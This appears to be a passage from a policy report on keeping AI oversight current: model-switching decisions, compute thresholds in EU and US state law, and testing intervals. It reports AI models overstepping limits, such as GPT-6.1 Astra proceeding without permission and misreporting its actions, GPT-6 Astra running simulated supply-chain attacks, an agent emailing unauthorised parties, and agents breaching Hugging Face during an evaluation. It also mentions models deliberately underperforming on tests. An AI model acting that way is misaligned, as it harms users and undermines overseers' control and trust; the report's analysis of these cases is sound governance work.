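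Many manufacturers get FDA clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change control plan, the FDA requires them to compare the new device with the version it originally cleared, before any changes under the plan. The insurer should likewise keep its January results as a fixed baseline. If it compared each update only with the previous one, five updates that each lowered accuracy by 2 points would all seem harmless, although together they would lower it by 10 points.

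Change control plans only partly solve the insurer's problem. A device manufacturer decides which changes to make, while the insurer has to accept whatever its provider changes. The plans are also limited to changes to the device itself, so a system could follow its plan and still fall behind as forgeries improve or cheaper competitors appear.

### Should the newest model replace the old one?

There is a good case for switching quickly. New models bring the gains in ability and most of the savings, so customers who never switch miss both. An organisation that has to defend itself against AI-assisted fraud or hacking may also be at a disadvantage with an old system. And if the provider withdraws the old version, a customer who has already tested a replacement won't have to choose one in a hurry.

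OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, illustrates the main risk. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model was better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests didn't accurately report what it had done.

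The improvement and the fault may be connected. OpenAI had reduced what it calls "model laziness", a model's tendency to give up before finishing a task. Persistence makes an agent more useful when a technical problem blocks it, but more dangerous when a rule does. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said safety involves a trade-off, and the company plans to investigate what caused the decline. A customer who measured only completed tasks would have judged the new model to be better.

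OpenAI found these problems before release, but customers can't rely on developers to hold back every model that gets worse in some way. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. AISI found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people use. According to The Next Web, Astra did this in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. The attacks were simulated, and AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers would probably see much lower rates.

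These cases show that a newer model can be both more capable and less obedient, but they don't show how often this happens. The press reports on GPT-6.1 Astra give no failure rates, and most of their details come from one Wall Street Journal article.

Switching also costs money. Suppose the insurer would spend $7,800 on further tests, new prompts and employee training, and each wrong draft costs $5 in employee time to correct. The new version's 6-point improvement means 300 fewer wrong drafts a month, which saves $1,500. After subtracting $200 for higher running costs, the insurer saves $1,300 a month and recovers the cost of switching in six months.

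That estimate is much less certain than it looks. The improvement could be anywhere from about 1 to 11 points, so the switch might take from three months to more than five years to pay for itself. The calculation also assumes that employees catch every wrong draft. A single forged claim for $1,000 that gets through would cancel most of a month's savings.

The frontier model is the most accurate of the four, but it isn't worth its price here. It would save $2,000 a month in corrections and cost an extra $4,000 to run. Based on the measured scores, the open-weight model would save about $100 a month, so recovering the cost of switching would take more than six years. These results would change if the insurer handled larger claims, where each mistake costs more, or if the price of the frontier model fell.

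The new version's three unauthorised actions matter more than the savings. In each case the agent emailed a hospital or hotel for records, although it had permission to contact only the customer. The insurer can change the email tool to accept only the customer's address, and then repeat the test. It shouldn't rely on a firmer instruction to prevent these emails.

If the new version passes, the insurer can use it for a tenth of its claims for a month and keep the old version for the rest. If the new version takes no unauthorised actions in those 500 claims, the true rate is probably below 0.6%. That could still mean up to 30 unauthorised actions a month once the agent handles every claim, so the limit on the email tool and the employee's approval have to stay.

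Forged documents remain a problem even with a better agent. If forgery skills have grown as expected, freely available models will have a time horizon of about 2.4 hours by June, and the fourfold margin will have shrunk to 1.7-fold. It will run out in September, just as the new document checks are ready. To restore the fourfold margin then, the checks would have to make a convincing forgery take 16 hours of skilled work instead of four. If that isn't realistic, the insurer should stop relying on how documents look and confirm bookings and bills directly with the airlines, hotels and hospitals that issued them.

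## Do safety rules triggered by computing power or by date keep up?

Fixed compute thresholds don't keep up with AI progress. Better methods reduce the training compute needed for a given ability, so a dangerous model can fall below the threshold, while larger budgets push more and more models above it. Reviews at fixed dates avoid this problem, but some laws allow a year between reviews, and a lot changes in that time at the current pace. Thresholds are still an easy way to decide which models to examine first, provided someone updates them and other rules cover the models they miss.

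### The thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act has the lowest threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task, has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A model with those capabilities counts as posing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026.

The company behind such a model must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). The notice is due within two weeks after the company meets the threshold or learns that it will, according to a recital of the Act reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. Companies usually know in advance, because they have to reserve the chips.

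California and New York both set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is already in force. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws count the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes by the developer. In both, most duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

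| Law | Threshold | Who can change it | Regular review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The Commission, by delegated act | None; "when necessary" |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | The state legislature | Yearly advice from the Department of Technology, due by January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | The state legislature | Yearly report with any recommended changes, from January 2028 |

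The Commission can use a delegated act to change details of a law without reopening the whole text. The Act requires it to do so when algorithms or hardware improve, so that the thresholds reflect the state of the art. In July 2026 the threshold was still the original 10^25. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules. The department can add reporting duties, but the 10^26 figure is in the statute, so changing it will probably take another legislative vote.

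The United States has no federal threshold of this kind. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the order as revoked.

### How better methods erode a threshold

If software progress cuts the compute needed for an ability by a factor of s each year, then after t years

compute needed = original compute / s^t

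The table applies this to an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today, using three rates from the range that most estimates support.

| Software progress per year | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 10 times | 10^24 | 10^23 | 10^22 |

Heim and Koessler calculate that one A100, an Nvidia chip from 2020, can perform at most 1.9 × 10^20 operations (FLOP) in a week. Training a model with 10^25 FLOP would therefore take about 53,000 of these chips a week. If the compute needed to reach the same ability falls threefold each year, about 2,000 chips would be enough after three years, or about 240 if it falls sixfold each year. Real training runs are slower and would need more chips, but the proportions stay the same.

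*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, concludes that this erosion would force governments to keep lowering the threshold to catch the same dangerous ability. It also concludes that training would move to clusters of chips too small for anyone to monitor, and that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough for training.

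The erosion may be slower than the table suggests. Some of the best methods save less compute in small training runs than in large ones, so each further reduction in compute could be harder. And if software progress were only 12% a year, the low rate that follows from Whitfill's correction, reaching the same ability would still take about 7 × 10^24 FLOP after three years. Because the estimates differ so much, legislators can't write a reliable yearly reduction in the threshold into law.

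Developers can also stay below a threshold without inventing anything. *Beyond Training* cites four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified:

- fine-tuning a smaller model that someone has already trained
- reusing parts of existing models
- expanding an existing model instead of starting again
- spending unusually large amounts of compute on inference

Distilling a small model from a large one is a related problem. New York's original act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended definition leaves them out unless they pass 10^26 operations themselves. Under an EU recital, training compute includes generating synthetic data, such as examples a large model writes for a smaller one, but the recital doesn't mention the compute used to train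 the large model.

### Why more models cross the same line

Growing training budgets create a problem for fixed compute thresholds, because they push more models over them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (90% intervals). It also forecasts that the number of models above any fixed threshold will grow by more each year. These forecasts come from estimating the total compute available for AI, then dividing the share used for training among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

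The paper treats its central forecasts as closer to a lower bound because its database includes only notable models. However, the trend it extrapolates ended before reasoning models appeared. Developers have since made some of their best models without increasing training compute at the old rate, so the forecasts could be too high.

The largest training runs also outgrow a fixed threshold quickly. In 2024, Heim and Koessler thought the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP probably covered several existing models and the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP probably covered none. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, they go from the EU threshold to the American one in about 17 months. The largest known run, for Grok 4, used about 50 times the EU threshold and five times the American one.

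As chips get cheaper, smaller companies can also afford to train models that cross the compute threshold. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million in 2024, counting only the compute for the final run. If price-performance improves 49% a year, the same run costs about $21 million three years later. The revenue test in the two state laws exempts small companies from most of the duties, even if they have a dangerous model. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation.

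Regulators therefore have to raise the threshold over time to single out the most advanced models, but lower it to keep catching a particular dangerous ability. Suppose 10^25 FLOP was right for both purposes in 2024. If training compute grew fivefold a year, the threshold for the most advanced models would rise to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP after two years. If software progress cut the compute needed for the dangerous ability threefold a year, the threshold for catching it would fall to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The two thresholds would then be 225 times apart, so no single number could serve both purposes.

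The EU seems to have chosen to adjust its threshold as the best models improve. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that the Commission may update the threshold so that it continues to single out the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler read the Act the same way, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The weakness of this approach is that a model that can help with cyberattacks can still do harm after a better one comes out.

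Even so, a regulator may not need to lower the threshold as fast as methods improve. Heim and Koessler point out that defences can improve too, so a model with the same ability may pose less risk a few years later. They treat the rate of software progress as the upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall.

### The compute that thresholds don't count

None of these thresholds includes inference compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. Someone later finds that letting the model reason for longer improves it as much as five times the training compute would. The model now performs like one trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the threshold, but its compute under the law is still 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

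Heim and Koessler knew that techniques applied after pre-training could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They still recommended counting only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. That advice is now outdated because developers have scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning models. The EU and the two states chose a better definition by also counting later training.

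Inference compute would be harder to count than training compute. A developer can closely plan how much compute a training run will use, but nobody knows before release how much customers will use. A customer could also use 100 times as much compute on one hard problem as on the next.

In the EU, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It considers other criteria, such as the model's abilities and number of users, but designation depends on someone first noticing what the model can do. California and New York define a frontier model by training compute alone, so their laws have no similar provision.

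### A first filter for closer examination

The researcher Sara Hooker has made the best-known case against compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that the thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk. More training compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to mean greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to mean more risk, but each link is imperfect. They argue that a threshold should only select models for further evaluation, and that the results should determine which safety measures those models need.

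Training compute has practical advantages for that purpose. A developer can calculate it before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design. A developer using the same methods can't cut compute much without making the model worse. Regulators in other fields use similar filters. For instance, the EU's Digital Services Act requires extra risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

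*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same position and adds that a compute threshold shouldn't decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. The AI Act largely follows this approach. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains that a company can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that its model's capabilities don't pose such a risk.

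This reply works well for harmless models above the threshold, because a mistake there leads only to some unnecessary testing. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, which may never undergo the evaluations meant to detect the danger. Software progress and inference compute both increase the number of such models.

Heim and Koessler recommend reviewing the threshold at least every couple of months. If software progress is threefold a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by about 17% in two months and by two-thirds in a year. California's process of yearly advice followed by a vote in the legislature is much slower than that.

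Several other measures could replace compute or add to it:

- **A moving threshold** could stay at a tenth of the largest training run. Based on Grok 4, it would now be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. It would follow the frontier automatically, but regulators would need to know the compute of the largest run, and older dangerous abilities would drop out of scope.
- **Training cost** was the measure in SB 1047, an earlier California bill with a threshold of $100 million, which the governor vetoed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives it as the main alternative to counting operations. As chips get cheaper, the same sum buys more compute, so the threshold rises without any change in the law.
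- **Capability tests** are closer to what matters, but developers can run them only once training is under way. Companies can also choose favourable tests, and models may deliberately underperform.
- **Effective compute** allows for better methods. Heim and Koessler think it could eventually become a standard measure, but they advise regulators against it for now. Researchers don't agree on which test to base it on, and outsiders can't easily check it.
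- **The number of users** shows how many people a failure could affect, but usually only after release.

Each of these is weak where training compute is strong, so Heim and Koessler recommend combining them, for example by following a compute threshold with capability tests. This would improve the later tests but wouldn't cover models below the threshold. To cover those models, a regulator needs something like the Commission's power to designate them.

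### When developers test their models again

AI companies have their own rules about when to repeat safety tests. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. Most of these frameworks are voluntary. The first frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in 2023 and 2024, used effective compute to decide when to test. OpenAI reportedly tested after each twofold increase, Anthropic after each fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after each sixfold increase.

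The formula for how long a safety margin lasts also gives the time between these tests. With training compute growing fivefold a year and software progress multiplying that by three to ten, effective compute grows 15- to 50-fold a year.

| Trigger | Time to reach it at 15-fold growth | Time to reach it at 50-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.1 months | 2.1 months |
| Fourfold | 6.1 months | 4.3 months |
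| Sixfold | 7.9 months | 5.5 months |

These triggers would require tests roughly every two to eight months, and sooner if progress speeds up. But a company has to estimate its own effective compute. Under a fourfold trigger, a company that believed its software improved threefold a year would expect to test every 6.1 months. If the true rate were tenfold, it should test every 4.3 months. The company would also have to decide how to count better prompts and tools.

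Anthropic dealt with part of this problem by adding a time limit. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called for a new assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods.

In 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around regular Risk Reports. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has a section on what these reports cover and when they are due. The blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* gives the interval as three to six months. Anthropic has also empowered the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, to request outside reviews of the reports and approve the reviewers. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research centre GovAI, calls the reports valuable for transparency but says they still rely largely on what the company says about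 itself.

OpenAI moved away earlier from using multiples of compute as a trigger. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies when a new or updated deployment could plausibly reach one of the framework's capability thresholds. This test covers improvements from any source, but it depends on the company's judgement of what is plausible.

The next table compares common review intervals with recent progress. It assumes that time horizons double every four months, the best ECI score rises by 14 points a year and a new model takes the lead every seven weeks.

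| Interval | Where it applies | Growth in time horizon | Gain in ECI points | New leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Summaries of risks from internal use, in California and New York | 1.7 times | 3.5 | about 2 |
| 6 months | Longest gap between Anthropic's Risk Reports | 2.8 times | 7 | about 4 |
| 12 months | Reviews of developers' safety frameworks, in California and New York | 8 times | 14 | about 7 |

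Three months is short enough for gradual progress, since a gain of 3.5 points is within the margin of error for a single model. Six months is harder to justify because one report might have to cover several major models. Anthropic, for example, announced Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 between April and July 2026. A year is too long between tests of a model's abilities, though it may be often enough to review the procedures for deciding when to test.

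The three-month interval in the state laws is also flexible. A developer in California can choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the state in writing, while in New York the regulator has to agree to the change.

Both laws also have triggers based on events, because sudden failures don't follow a schedule. Developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

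Testing every model before release would still have been too late to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during an evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model that escaped. The company now requires monitoring for its most capable training runs, which adds about 20% to the compute they need. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company is strengthening safeguards at every stage of training.

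OpenAI also showed how a trigger based on ability can work. Early evidence suggested that GPT-6 Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattack skills in the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a significant number of research projects on Astra and cyber skills then stayed paused until they could meet a stricter security standard. OpenAI could respond without waiting for a date or a compute total, but it had to notice the evidence and act against its commercial interest.

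### What "state of the art" means in law

European law also ties some duties to the state of the art, so they change without lawmakers setting a new number or date. The people and kinds of knowledge the phrase applies to vary by rule.

| Rule | Who must keep up | With what | As of when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 51 | The European Commission | Progress in AI, when it sets thresholds | Whenever an update is necessary |
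| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk | Methods for testing models | Each time they evaluate a model |
| Code of practice | Companies that have signed it | The forefront of safety research and practice | Throughout a model's life |
| Product liability directive | Manufacturers | Scientific and technical knowledge about defects | At release, and while they control the product |

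Article 55, reproduced in the compliance company Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires providers to evaluate their models with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This standard applies to the tests, so a company with a mediocre model still has to test it well. The most natural reading is that a new evaluation has to use the methods available at that time, even if the model is a year old. For high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, the Act refers instead to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art. That is a lower bar, because a method can be at the forefront of research well before most experts accept it.

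The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond ordinary best practice. Companies that sign it agree to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, and the code suggests inference compute as one possible basis. These commitments partly fill the gap left by the Act's threshold.

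Product liability law applies after someone has been harmed. The EU's new directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states can restrict this defence, known as the development-risk defence.

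This defence is hard to establish. In a 1997 case about the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that the relevant knowledge includes the most advanced research that was accessible, regardless of industry practice. An AI company therefore couldn't excuse itself by showing that its competitors skipped the same test. But it might have a defence if the only evidence of the defect was in another developer's unpublished results.

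The relevant date can also move. Under the old directive, knowledge counted up to when the product went into circulation. Under the new one, it counts for as long as the product remains under the manufacturer's control, which can include the ability to supply software updates. Suppose a company releases an AI agent in January and researchers publish a way to hijack it in March. If the company still updates the agent and a customer is harmed in June, the company can't defend itself by citing what experts knew in January.

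Under the directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a manufacturer doesn't have to match every new model. It can keep selling an older model, but it has to keep up with research on that model's faults. To use the development-risk defence, it will need dated records of its tests and of the research available when it ran them.
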